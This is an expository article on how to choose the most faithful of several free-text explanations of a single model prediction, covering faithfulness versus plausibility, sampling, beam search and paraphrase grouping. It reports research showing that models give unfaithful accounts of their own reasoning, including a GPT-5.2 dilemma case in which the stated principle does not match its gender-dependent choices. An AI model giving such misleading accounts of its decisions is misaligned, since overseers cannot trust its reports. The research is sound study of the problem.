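# Choosing the most faithful of several explanations for one model prediction, and how faithfulness is judged

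## Predictions, explanations and faithfulness

When a language model or classifier outputs a decision about its input, such as a yes or no, a diagnosis, or a label like "reject", researchers call that output a prediction, whether or not it concerns the future. A free-text explanation, which many papers call a "rationale", is a sentence or paragraph that states in ordinary language why the model made that prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) contrasts it with a highlight explanation, which only marks the important words of the input. Free text can also include information that the input does not contain. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a model asked "Can eagles fly?" may answer "yes" (the prediction) and add that all birds can fly (the explanation).

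One model can produce many explanations of one prediction, and they can conflict. The following example is invented, and it will come back often. A company uses a model to screen job applications. One applicant has two years' experience and an 18-month gap in her employment, and the model rejects her. Asked why, it produces six candidates, that is, six explanations of the same prediction on the same input:

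| Candidate | Text | Reason named |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | "Two years' experience is too little for this job." | experience |
| A2 | "The job calls for more than the two years she has worked." | experience |
| B1 | "There is an 18-month gap in her employment." | gap |
| B2 | "She was out of work for a year and a half." | gap |
| B3 | "Her employment history has a break of 18 months." | gap |
| C | "She has only two years' experience, and there is an 18-month gap in her employment." | both |

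Suppose someone edits the application and runs the model again. If only the gap is removed, the model accepts her with her two years' experience. If the gap stays and her experience is raised to six years, the model still rejects her. These results favour the B candidates over the A candidates. They don't prove that the model ignores experience, since ten years might have changed the decision, and nobody can observe the model's true reason directly.

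### Before the answer or after it

A language model writes its text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what already stands on the page. The order of answer and explanation therefore matters. In a post-hoc explanation the model gives its answer first and then justifies it. In chain of thought it first writes out its reasoning, step by step, and then gives an answer that depends on the input and on the reasoning together. With $x$ for the input, $y$ for the prediction, $e$ for the explanation and "$\sim$" for "drawn from the model's probabilities", the two procedures are:

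- post-hoc: $y \sim p(y \mid x)$, then $e \sim p(e \mid x, y)$
- chain of thought: $e \sim p(e \mid x)$, then $y \sim p(y \mid x, e)$

A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer, so it cannot have caused the answer, though it may still describe the cause correctly. Chain-of-thought text could have influenced the answer, so Chen and colleagues conjectured that it would reveal more about the decision. But when they tested how well people could infer a model's answers to related questions from its explanations, chain of thought did not substantially outperform post-hoc explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar comparison with language models as the judges. Chain of thought raised a weaker judge's accuracy by 0.302 on average and post-hoc explanations raised it by 0.315; for a stronger judge, the gains were 0.149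 and 0.156.

Those experiments covered older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models trained to reason at length could behave differently. In general, though, a chain of thought may not faithfully show how a model reached its answer. As Sun points out, researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to get better answers, and a coherent chain can still rationalise an answer that other factors determined.

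### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with a separate component that writes explanations and was trained on ones people wrote. This training favours text that people find natural, but does not guarantee that the text matches how the model decided. They also describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case in that situation.

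The applicant's case is similar. Employers often turn people down for lack of experience, so A1 sounds reasonable, arguably more so than B1, but the edits still suggest that the gap led to the prediction.

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates the difference between faithfulness and plausibility with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Developers could also ask users how they would make the decision themselves, then present those reasons as the model's. That explanation would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. An odd explanation can still be faithful. If an explanation attributes a film-review classifier's verdict to words like "the" and "a", the explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may really rely on those words.

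Asking people to rate explanations is a poor test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg reject it because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject using human-provided correct answers, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. Chen and colleagues give some support to the concern about ratings, since they found no correlation between how plausible explanations were and how accurately people could infer the model's other answers from them.

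Faithfulness also differs from factual truth. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes two altered copies of a language model, one edited to treat Berlin as the capital of France and the other to treat London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, they should both answer "No". The explanation "Because Berlin is the capital of France" is factually false, but it is faithful for the Berlin model's answer and unfaithful for the London model's.

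The term "reasoning process" is still loosely defined. Lyu and colleagues note that the field has no consistent formal definition of faithfulness and that researchers tend to define it by whatever test they use. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If a model changes its diagnosis of heart disease between two patients who differ only in age, a faithful explanation should mention age. In one failure they report, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. The principle was plausible, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted the second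 answer wrongly.

This suggests treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. An explanation approximates the model's process, so it loses information and will deviate from what the model does on some inputs. Under a strict yes-or-no standard, a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask instead for a "grayscale" that could apply to a whole task, a neighbourhood of similar inputs or a single input. Choosing between explanations of one prediction involves the single-input case, and requires only that some candidates be more faithful than others.

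Researchers on summarisation use "faithful" in a different sense, calling a summary faithful if the source document supports what it contains. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and found unsupported content in more than 70% of them. One system dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but counted as unfaithful because the article did not mention the year. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives both meanings, which are easy to confuse. For example, A1 is true to the application about her two years' experience, but it is probably wrong about why the model rejected her.

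### How candidates can differ

Candidate explanations can differ only in wording, as B1, B2 and B3 do, or very nearly do. Bhagat and Hovy note in *What Is a Paraphrase?* that the logical definition of a paraphrase requires strict equivalence of meaning, while linguists accept "quasi-paraphrases" with approximately the same meaning. The strict definition is the useful one here.

Candidate explanations can also differ in detail or scope. Chen and colleagues compare "Humans do not consume meat" with "Muslims do not consume pork", and the first bears on a much wider range of questions. In the hiring case, one explanation might attribute the rejection to "a gap in her employment" and another to "a gap of more than a year". These imply different outcomes for somebody who took six months off.

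Candidates can also name different reasons, as A1 and B1 do. C is harder to classify because it shares a reason with each of them. Lyu and colleagues list two opposing principles: an explanation should cover all the relevant factors (completeness) and include only the necessary ones (minimality). If experience played some part in the decision, C is more complete than B1, but if it played none, C includes an irrelevant factor that could mislead. The two edits to the application suggest that the gap was important, but they cannot show whether experience also played a part.

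Choosing the most faithful explanation matters mainly when the candidates differ in scope or in the reasons they give. If two texts, such as B1 and B2, mean strictly the same thing, they make the same claim about the model and are equally accurate. B1 might be more readable than B2, but it isn't more faithful. If a faithfulness score rates B1 well above B2, the difference reflects something other than the reasons given.

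One objection is that readers don't treat such sentences as equivalent. A reader who sees "all birds can fly" will expect the model to say that penguins can fly, while "birds can fly" leaves room for exceptions. Linguists call unquantified generalisations like "birds can fly" generics. According to *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, a paper on how people interpret generics, "birds fly" is true despite penguins and ostriches, but "all birds fly" is not. Nor can generics always be read as "most". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives the example "ticks carry Lyme disease", which people accept although only about one tick in a hundred does.

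In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two language models how broadly 18 research conclusions applied, with each conclusion worded in different ways. On a five-point scale, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics with the same content. Explanations vary in the same way. "The model rejected her for her employment gap" describes one decision, whereas "the model rejects applicants with employment gaps" invites a prediction about the next applicant.

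Most of the objection, though, concerns sentences that are not strict paraphrases. "Birds can fly" and "all birds can fly" look similar but make different claims, so they differ in scope. Near-identical candidates therefore need checking before anyone treats them as interchangeable.

Part of the objection still holds, because if faithfulness depends on what an observer can predict, as Mayne and colleagues propose, then wording that misleads observers makes an explanation less faithful even when its literal content is accurate. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), Jacovi and Goldberg argued that accuracy about the model's steps is not enough and that what people take an explanation to mean also matters. They imagine a film-review classifier with two parts: a selector that picks out words from the review, and a predictor that decides from those words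 alone. The selector passes on "disappointed", and the predictor returns a negative verdict. By the usual standard, the highlighted word is a faithful explanation, since the predictor received nothing else. But the selector picked it only because the film was about Iran, and changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the verdict, so a reader shown only "disappointed" would infer the wrong reason.

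For B1, B2 and B3, such effects are probably small compared with the difference between attributing the prediction to the gap and attributing it to her experience. This is a guess about readers that an experiment could disprove.

### The selection problem

Let $M$ be the model, $x$ the input (the application) and $y$ the prediction ("reject"). A generator, which may be $M$ itself, produces $N$ candidates $e_1, \dots, e_N$, all explaining the same $y$ for the same $x$. A faithfulness score $F(x, y, e, M)$, in Zaman and Srivastava's notation, assigns each candidate a real number, with higher numbers meant to indicate greater faithfulness. The system then outputs

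$$e^{*} = \underset{e_i \in \{e_1, \dots, e_N\}}{\arg\max}\; F(x, y, e_i, M),$$

which is simply the candidate with the highest score. Maximum-likelihood decoding, by contrast, outputs the text to which the generator gives the highest probability.

The score $F$ has to depend on the model $M$ as well as on $x$, $y$ and $e$. The Berlin and London models give the same answer to the same question, so a score based only on $x$, $y$ and $e$ would rate "because Berlin is the capital of France" the same for both. To separate them, $F$ has to use information about the model itself, such as its behaviour on other inputs or its internal computations.

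Zaman and Srivastava also write $u \succ v$ when explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ when $F$ gives $u$ the higher score. A system can only act on the scores. If $F$ gives higher scores to explanations that mention experience, the system will output A1 or A2 even though the pool contains the B candidates. Even a perfect $F$ can only rank what the generator has produced. If the pool contained only A1 and A2, the applicant would still be told that she lacked experience.

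## Producing several explanations of one prediction

A pool of candidate explanations comes from running a generator many times, or in several different ways, on the same input and prediction. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) presents 428,000 explanations of more than 85,000 decisions by two language models, or about five per decision.

### Why the prediction must stay fixed

Suppose the company runs its hiring model six times, and each time the model writes a new decision and an explanation. Four runs reject the applicant and two accept her. An explanation from an accepting run, such as "Her qualifications fit the job", may be faithful to that run, but it cannot explain a rejection. If all six explanations were ranked together by score, the top one might explain a decision the applicant never received.

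Discarding the runs that accept the applicant helps, but it may not be enough. If the model uses chain of thought, each sample is a new decision influenced by its own text. One run might reject her after writing about her experience and another after writing about the gap, and each text could be faithful to its own run. But neither would show why the model rejected her in the run that the company acted on.

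Post-hoc explanation avoids this problem because a system can draw the prediction $y$ once and then sample as many explanations of it as it needs from $p(e \mid x, y)$. Zhao and Daumé (2025) did this in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* with models that judge whether hotel and product reviews are genuine. They give the model the review again, along with its own answer (say, "Truthful"), and ask for the main reasons why the review is truthful.

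Stating the answer in the prompt makes the candidate explanations comparable, but it doesn't make any of them faithful, because a generator can usually find something to support whatever answer it is given. In an example from Zhao and Daumé, GPT-4 cited a hotel review's very positive language as a reason to think the review was truthful, and cited the same language as a reason to think it was deceptive when that was the answer to explain.

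### Sampling and beam search

The simplest way to get different explanations is to sample. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ that could come next. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how those scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

At temperature $T = 1$, the system samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, until the system writes nearly the same text every time. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely, which produces rarer reasons but also more nonsense. In the hiring case, the system receives the application, the decision "reject" and a request for reasons, and each repetition yields one candidate explanation. At a very low temperature, six repetitions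 might produce A1 six times.

The number of samples needed depends on how often the generator produces the reason that matters. If each sample independently includes that reason with probability $q$, at least one of $N$ samples includes it with probability $1 - (1 - q)^N$. For a reason that appears in 5% of samples, this probability is about 23% with five samples, 64% with 20 and 99% with 100. If the generator never produces the reason, neither more samples nor a better selector will help.

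Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tried different numbers of candidate explanations and different temperatures on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their faithfulness test inserts a word into the input. If the prediction changes and the explanation of the new prediction does not contain the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. Measured unfaithfulness fell as the number of candidates grew, with clear gains up to 20, and a temperature of 1.0 did better than lower ones. In the main experiment, choosing from 20 candidates lowered the average unfaithfulness rate from 54.81% to 49.74%.

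Their selector for those pools used no information about the decision, though. It converted each explanation into a vector that represents its meaning, averaged the vectors, and returned the explanation closest to the average, which is the most typical one. If the company sampled five explanations about experience and one about the gap, the method would very likely return one about experience, regardless of how edits to the application affected the decision.

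Beam search looks for probable texts instead of drawing at random. With a beam width of three, the system keeps the three most probable beginnings, extends each by one token in every possible way, keeps the three most probable results, and repeats until the texts are complete. The same input always gives the same output. Because the beginnings compete with one another, those that give one reason can displace all the others early. For example, if all three remaining beginnings start with "Two years' experience is", the finished texts might end with "too little for this job", "too little for this role" and "not enough for this job". The applicant would then learn the same thing whichever one the selector returned.

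*MaNtLE* (Menon, Zaman and Srivastava, 2023) generated 20 explanations at a time by beam search. These often repeated one feature of the input, so the paper switched to prompting for one feature at a time.

### Steering the generator towards different reasons

Pointing the generator at a particular part of the input is a more direct way to get different reasons. *LIREx* (Zhao and Vydiswaran, 2020) does this for natural language inference, a task in which a model decides how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. In one example, the premise describes a man standing on his motorbike and the hypothesis is "A man sitting in a car". The label is contradiction for two separate reasons: a man cannot stand and sit at once,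 and a motorbike is not a car.

Zhao and Vydiswaran trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human-written explanations, using square brackets to mark the words in each hypothesis that mattered to the writer. After training, moving the brackets changes the explanation. In one example, the premise was about families queuing for a ride at an amusement park, and the hypothesis was "People are waiting to see a movie". They bracketed each of the hypothesis's seven words in turn and got seven different explanations, five of which they judged valid. With "see" in brackets, GPT-2 wrote "To ride and to see are different". With "movie" in brackets, it wrote that waiting in line at an amusement park doesn't mean the families are waiting to see a movie.

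The correct label here is contradiction, but the explanation for "movie" supports "neutral", because it gives a reason why the hypothesis doesn't follow rather than why it is false. So the seven texts don't all explain the same prediction. Zhao and Vydiswaran hid the label from the generator because generators given a label tended to write bad arguments for it. Their example of an explanation written to fit "contradiction" is "A man playing the drums isn't playing a musical instrument".

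Removing such text made sense because the explanations were meant to help a model find the right label. It is riskier when explaining a prediction that a model has already made. A model that wrongly labels the drummer sentence a contradiction may treat drums as something other than an instrument, in which case the absurd explanation is faithful. A system that explains existing predictions should therefore state the prediction as well as mark the words, and should not discard a candidate explanation just because it is false.

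### One generator for each label

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, each on human explanations for one of the three labels in the same task. For every pair of sentences, the copies write one argument for entailment, one for contradiction and one for neutral. Another model, called the explanation processor, reads the arguments, usually along with the sentences, and scores the labels. The system outputs the highest-scoring label and its argument.

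This gives one explanation for each of three possible predictions, so only one explains the prediction the system makes. A developer could get several explanations of that prediction by sampling repeatedly from the generator for the chosen label, but this would not by itself make the reasons differ.

Kumar and Talukdar also built a post-hoc version of NILE. An ordinary classifier reads the two sentences and picks a label, and the system then attaches the explanation already written for that label. This version reached 91.49% accuracy on the test set, slightly above the 90.73% and 90.91% of the two main versions. But its explanations do not affect its predictions, and Kumar and Talukdar point out that they need not reflect the classifier's reason for choosing the label.

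In the main versions, the explanation can influence the label, so Kumar and Talukdar tested whether it did. They replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair of sentences. If the processor relied on the explanations' content, its accuracy should have fallen sharply. In an early version it fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. Explanations for different labels tend to have different forms, and the processor had apparently learned to recognise the form and ignore most of the content. They then added training examples in which the processor had to score the right explanation above others of the same form taken from elsewhere. After that, the same swap cut accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, about chance for three labels.

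This is good evidence that the content of the explanations mattered to the retrained processor. The finding applies only to a system that reads explanations before it predicts, not to one that predicts first and explains later.

LIREx also chooses among three explanations, but with a different selector. For each label, one component marks the relevant words in the hypothesis, and the generator writes an explanation from those words. The selector, a classifier trained on the original task, then picks the explanation for the label to which it assigns the highest probability. A final model predicts the label from the sentences and that explanation. Accuracy rose from 91.55% without explanations to 91.87% with them.

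The choice of explanation made little difference to the final model. When Zhao and Vydiswaran gave it one of the three explanations at random instead of the selector's choice, accuracy fell only from 91.80% to 91.55%. They take this as a sign that all three were relevant. The model may also have relied mainly on the original sentences, which would fit with its accuracy of 91.07% without any explanations. LIREx produces varied explanations, but its selector is designed to pick the one most likely to go with the correct label, rather than the one that reflects a model's decision.

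### Rewriting an existing explanation

A system can also start from one explanation and ask the model to revise it. In the procedure that Wang and Atanasova designed, the model first gives an answer $y$ and an initial explanation $e^0$. It then receives the input, the answer, the current explanation and some feedback, and writes a new explanation. With $f$ for the feedback and $r$ for the round, this is

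$$e^{r} = M(x, y, e^{r-1}, f),$$

where the answer $y$ never changes. Three rounds leave four candidates, $e^0$ to $e^3$, although Wang and Atanasova simply keep the last. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses rewriting too, with a prompt that supplies the original question, reasoning and answer.

Wang and Atanasova compared two kinds of feedback. The model either criticised its own explanation in prose or received a list of the five input words that mattered most to the answer. The list came either from attributions computed from the model's internals or from the model's own ratings of the words. After three rounds, the average rates of measured unfaithfulness were as follows.

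| Method | Unfaithful explanations |
|---|---|
| Initial explanation | 54.81% |
| Most typical of 20 samples | 49.74% |
| Rewriting after self-criticism in prose | 47.58% |
| Rewriting with words the model rated itself | 37.23% |
| Rewriting with words from attributions (best version) | 36.02% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The best-performing rewriting methods had a list of important words, but the selector for the samples did not, so the table does not show that rewriting is better than sampling. A fairer comparison would use the same list to choose among the 20 samples.

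The test also suits this kind of feedback, because an inserted word that changed the prediction is likely to be on the list of important words, and an explanation passes if it contains that word anywhere. Longer explanations have more chances to pass, and explanations did get longer with each round. Wang and Atanasova argue that length cannot account for all of the gains, because self-criticism in prose produced the longest explanations and the smallest gains. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a rewritten explanation gives the listed word as a reason or only mentions it.

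They also prompt the model to keep any correct parts of the original when rewriting it. If A1 were rewritten with "gap" on the list of important words, the result would probably be something like C, which names both her experience and the gap. That is useful if both influenced the prediction, but if only the gap did, a pool made entirely by rewriting A1 might never contain B1.

### Early systems that generated many and chose one

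Researchers were generating large pools of explanations and selecting from them well before the current interest in faithfulness scores. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, worked with a classifier that identifies bird species in photographs. An existing generator wrote sentences to justify the classifier's choice, like "This is a Cardinal because it is a red bird with a red beak". The generator received the image and the predicted species. Its training rewarded it for mentioning features typical of that species, so it sometimes mentioned one that the bird in the photograph did not have.

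To deal with this, Hendricks and colleagues sampled 100 sentences for each image and ranked them in four steps:

1. A program splits each sentence into phrases such as "red beak" and "black face".
2. A separate model looks for each phrase in the image and returns the region that fits best, with a score for the fit.
3. Another model, the phrase-critic, turns the phrases, regions and scores into a single number for the whole sentence.
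4. The system drops sentences to which the generator gave a very low probability and returns the highest-scoring one that remains.

The fourth step filters out clumsy sentences. Without it, a sentence that mentioned a bird's long neck twice could score well, because the bird did have a long neck.

To train the phrase-critic, they took true descriptions and made false ones by changing details, for instance turning "red head" into "black head". With $S^{+}$ for the score of the true sentence and $S^{-}$ for the false one, training minimised

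$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; S^{-} - S^{+} + 1),$$

which reaches zero once the true sentence scores at least one point higher.

People then checked the chosen sentences on 2,000 test images. With the phrase-critic, every phrase in the sentence was correct for 61.97% of images, against 52.10% when the system chose the sentence with the highest probability. (The paper's running text gives 59.67% and 51.49%.) Averaging the scores from the phrase-finding model did worse than either, at 49.85%.

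*Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017) shows some of the 100 sentences its phrase-critic ranked for a photograph of a Brewer Blackbird. The top three all described a black bird with a pale eye and a black beak, so even a pool of 100 had near-repetitions at the top. The best sentence, which scored 1.46, called the beak long and pointy, while the third, which scored 1.32, called it short. The phrase-critic gave the worst sentence, about a blue bird with a yellow eye, a much lower score of −2.88, but it was much less sensitive to finer differences.

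The phrase-critic measures whether a sentence is true of the image. "A red bird with a red beak" would have scored well even if the classifier had recognised the cardinal from the branch behind it. In the hiring case, such a score could not be used to choose between A1 and B1, because the applicant has both two years' experience and an 18-month gap. Hendricks and colleagues openly described their sentences as "rationalizations" that set out evidence for a decision, and distinguished them from explanations of what happens inside the network.

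In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to GPT-3, a large language model. They showed it between 8 and 24 examples of questions with answers and well-written explanations, then a new question and its answer, and had it write five explanations. One came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and four from sampling. Three crowdworkers then judged whether each explanation was acceptable.

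The sampled explanations were individually worse than the greedy ones. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, all three raters accepted 46.3% of the greedy explanations but only 25.1% of the sampled ones. Yet 79.5% of the questions had at least one explanation among the five that all three accepted. For natural language inference, the corresponding figures were 31.5%, 11.3% and 51.2%. Generating varied explanations can therefore be useful even when they are poor on average, if there is a way to identify the good ones.

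To choose among GPT-3's explanations, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a smaller language model on crowdworkers' judgements to predict whether people would find an explanation acceptable, given the question and answer. On the CommonsenseQA test questions, all three raters accepted the model's top choice 59.9% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability and 30.6% for a random pick. The corresponding figures for natural language inference were 38.7%, 32.0% and 14.7%. A version of the model given only the explanation still beat the random pick, with 47.3% on CommonsenseQA and 30.9% on natural language inference, which suggests that raters responded partly to qualities such as grammar.

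This filter selects for plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, which is all the experiment was designed to measure. Each prompt included the correct answer from the dataset, whether or not GPT-3 would have chosen it. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this because in pilot studies they found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. When they asked GPT-3 to answer the questions, it got 50.8% right on CommonsenseQA and 46% on natural language inference, so roughly half the explanations were for answers that GPT-3 did not give. People found those explanations about as acceptable as the rest. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that GPT-3's explanations were not faithful enough for real-world use.

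## Why the most probable explanation need not be the most faithful

Most systems output a single explanation rather than generating several candidates to choose from. It is usually the text to which the generator gives the highest probability, or the most probable text that a quick search can find. Whether that text is likely to be faithful depends on what the probability measures, which depends on how the generator was trained.

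### Training and decoding by likelihood

To build a generator, a developer can collect inputs, answers and explanations that people wrote, and then adjust the model's weights so that those explanations become probable. This is maximum-likelihood training. With $e_t$ for the $t$-th token of an explanation and $e_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,y,e)} \sum_{t} \log p(e_t \mid x, y, e_{<t}),$$

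where the outer sum runs over the collected examples. The loss falls whenever the model gives more probability to the next word that a person actually wrote. General-purpose language models start out with the same kind of objective on a much broader collection of text.

Maximum-likelihood decoding then looks for the explanation

$$\hat{e} = \underset{e}{\arg\max}\; p(e \mid x, y) = \underset{e}{\arg\max} \prod_t p(e_t \mid x, y, e_{<t}).$$

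No system can check every possible text, so in practice systems approximate the most probable one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) point out in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* that this may not find the most probable text, because each choice is only locally the best.

The hiring example shows how greedy decoding can miss. Suppose the generator gives the six candidates these probabilities:

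| Candidate | Reason named | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | experience | 0.20 |
| A2 | experience | 0.10 |
| B1 | gap | 0.15 |
| B2 | gap | 0.14 |
| B3 | gap | 0.13 |
| C | both | 0.08 |
| All other texts | various | 0.20 |

If each word is a token and the other texts begin with a variety of other words, "She" has a probability of 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22, because both B2 and C begin with it, and "Two" has a probability of 0.20. Greedy decoding therefore picks "She", then "was" (0.14 / 0.22, or about 64%), and produces B2, even though A1 is the most probable text. Beam search with a width of two keeps both "She" and "Two" and finds A1. The applicant hears about her employment gap in one case and her experience in the other, because B2 and C happen to share a first word.

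### What the probability leaves out

The people who wrote the training explanations knew the input and the answer. A generator trained on their explanations gives high probability to what a person would probably write when given an application like this one and a rejection. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) write in *Surface Form Competition* that language models "only model what people are likely to write".

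At decoding time, the generator receives the decision as a label, "reject", with no record of how the model computed it. So if one hiring model rejects the applicant for her gap and another rejects her for her experience, the generator outputs A1 for both. The same problem arose with the Berlin and London models.

Some real systems work this way. *Personalized Prompt Learning for Explainable Recommendation* (Li, Zhang and Chen, 2022) describes a generator that explains why a website recommends a hotel, film or restaurant to a user. It learns by maximum likelihood from sentences in TripAdvisor, Amazon and Yelp reviews, and writes its explanations by greedy decoding. Its only inputs are the identities of the user and the item, or features associated with them, such as "gym" and "breakfast", so its explanation can't depend on why the recommender chose the item. For example, it might praise a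 hotel's breakfast even if the hotel ranked first because it had paid for the position. Li and colleagues present the generator's independence from the recommender as an advantage, since it can work alongside any recommendation model.

The argument is weaker when the hiring model explains itself. The probabilities then come from the same weights that made the decision, and whatever led to "reject" may also influence the words that follow. The most probable explanation could well be faithful more often than chance. Still, the training objective doesn't require this. It rewards A1 whenever a person would have written it, whether or not the decision depends on experience. Experiments are needed to find out how much a model's own probabilities reveal about its reasons, and a high probability alone is not evidence that they reveal much.

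The argument also depends on the training examples. A generator trained by maximum likelihood assigns high probability to explanations like those it was trained on, so training it on explanations already known to be faithful would make faithful ones more probable. But explanations that people wrote to justify correct answers are not known to be faithful.

### Probability divided among paraphrases

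The probability of a single text can mislead even as a measure of what the generator expects, because the same reason can be worded in many ways. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to one, so probability given to one wording is unavailable to the others. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In their example, GPT-3 has to pick the most populous nation in North America from two options. It picks correctly between "USA" and "Canada", but when "USA" is replaced with the rarer "U.S. of A.", it gives "Canada" the higher probability.

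In the hiring case, A1 is the most probable text at 0.20, but the three gap explanations together have 0.15 + 0.14 + 0.13 = 0.42, against 0.30 for the two about experience. Counting C towards both reasons gives 0.50 against 0.38. About six in ten samples that name just one of these reasons will name the gap. Maximum-likelihood decoding still outputs experience, because the generator spreads the gap reason over three wordings and the experience reason over only two.

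The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of texts that mean the same. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define the probability of a meaning $c$ as

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x),$$

where the sum runs over every text $s$ with that meaning. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, then Paris as a meaning has 0.9.

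Kuhn and colleagues group texts automatically by sampling several answers and comparing them in pairs with a natural language inference model. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other, given the question. They checked 300 of these judgements by hand for each of two question-answering datasets and found accuracies of 92.7% and 95.5%. They use the groups to compute semantic entropy, which is low when most of the probability falls on one meaning and high when it is spread over several. Semantic entropy is their measure of a model's uncertainty, but the same groups could also be used to select an explanation. The choice would be the most probable member of the most probable group, which here would be B1.

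A system doesn't need the probabilities, because it can instead count how many samples fall into each group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also use this version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. With 100 samples of the hiring explanation, about 42 would name only the gap and about 30 would name only her experience.

Grouping is harder for explanations than for one-word answers. B1 follows from C but not the reverse, so the two-way test puts C in its own group even though it shares a reason with the others. Small differences in detail can also split groups. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of a television service, their method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and treated the model as uncertain. For explanations, such a split may be correct, because a difference in detail can be a difference in scope. *Embedding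 Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the inference model with distances between vectors that represent the texts. This avoids testing for entailment, but closeness is a looser condition than mutual entailment, so explanations that name a six-month and an 18-month gap might easily end up in the same group.

In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed that competition between wordings cannot change the winner if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the lead. Suppose the two leading options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, leaving 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to paraphrases of the second option, its total would be 0.45, still below 0.55. They found that putting the answer choices and two worked examples in the prompt was enough to rule out any effect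 in at least 95% of cases for models trained to follow instructions.

Free-text explanation lacks this protection because the generator isn't given a set of wordings to choose from. If A1 and B1 are the two options, A1 is more probable by 0.05, and the other texts have a combined probability of 0.65. A developer could imitate the multiple-choice format by listing the candidates in a prompt and asking the model to pick one by letter. This would mostly stop probability from being split between wordings, but the model would still pick the most probable answer.

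Grouping paraphrases corrects for how many ways there are to say something, but it can't correct a generator that habitually cites experience when the gap was responsible. Suppose the example is changed so that A2 has a probability of 0.25 and all other texts together have 0.05, and further tests have established that the hiring model ignores experience. A2 is now the most probable single text, and experience also has the larger total, 0.45 against 0.42, so adding up the paraphrases picks the wrong reason as well. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a corresponding limit in their own method. It detects answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next, but "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

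### What very probable text is like

Research on machine translation, though not about explanations, gives another reason for caution about choosing the most probable output. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) devised a search that always finds a translation model's most probable output, and ran it on a standard English-German test set. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Ordinary beam search had hidden the problem because it usually failed to find the most probable translation, even with a beam width of 100. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that a similar model's translation quality peaked at a beam width of 10 and declined at larger widths because the translations became too short.

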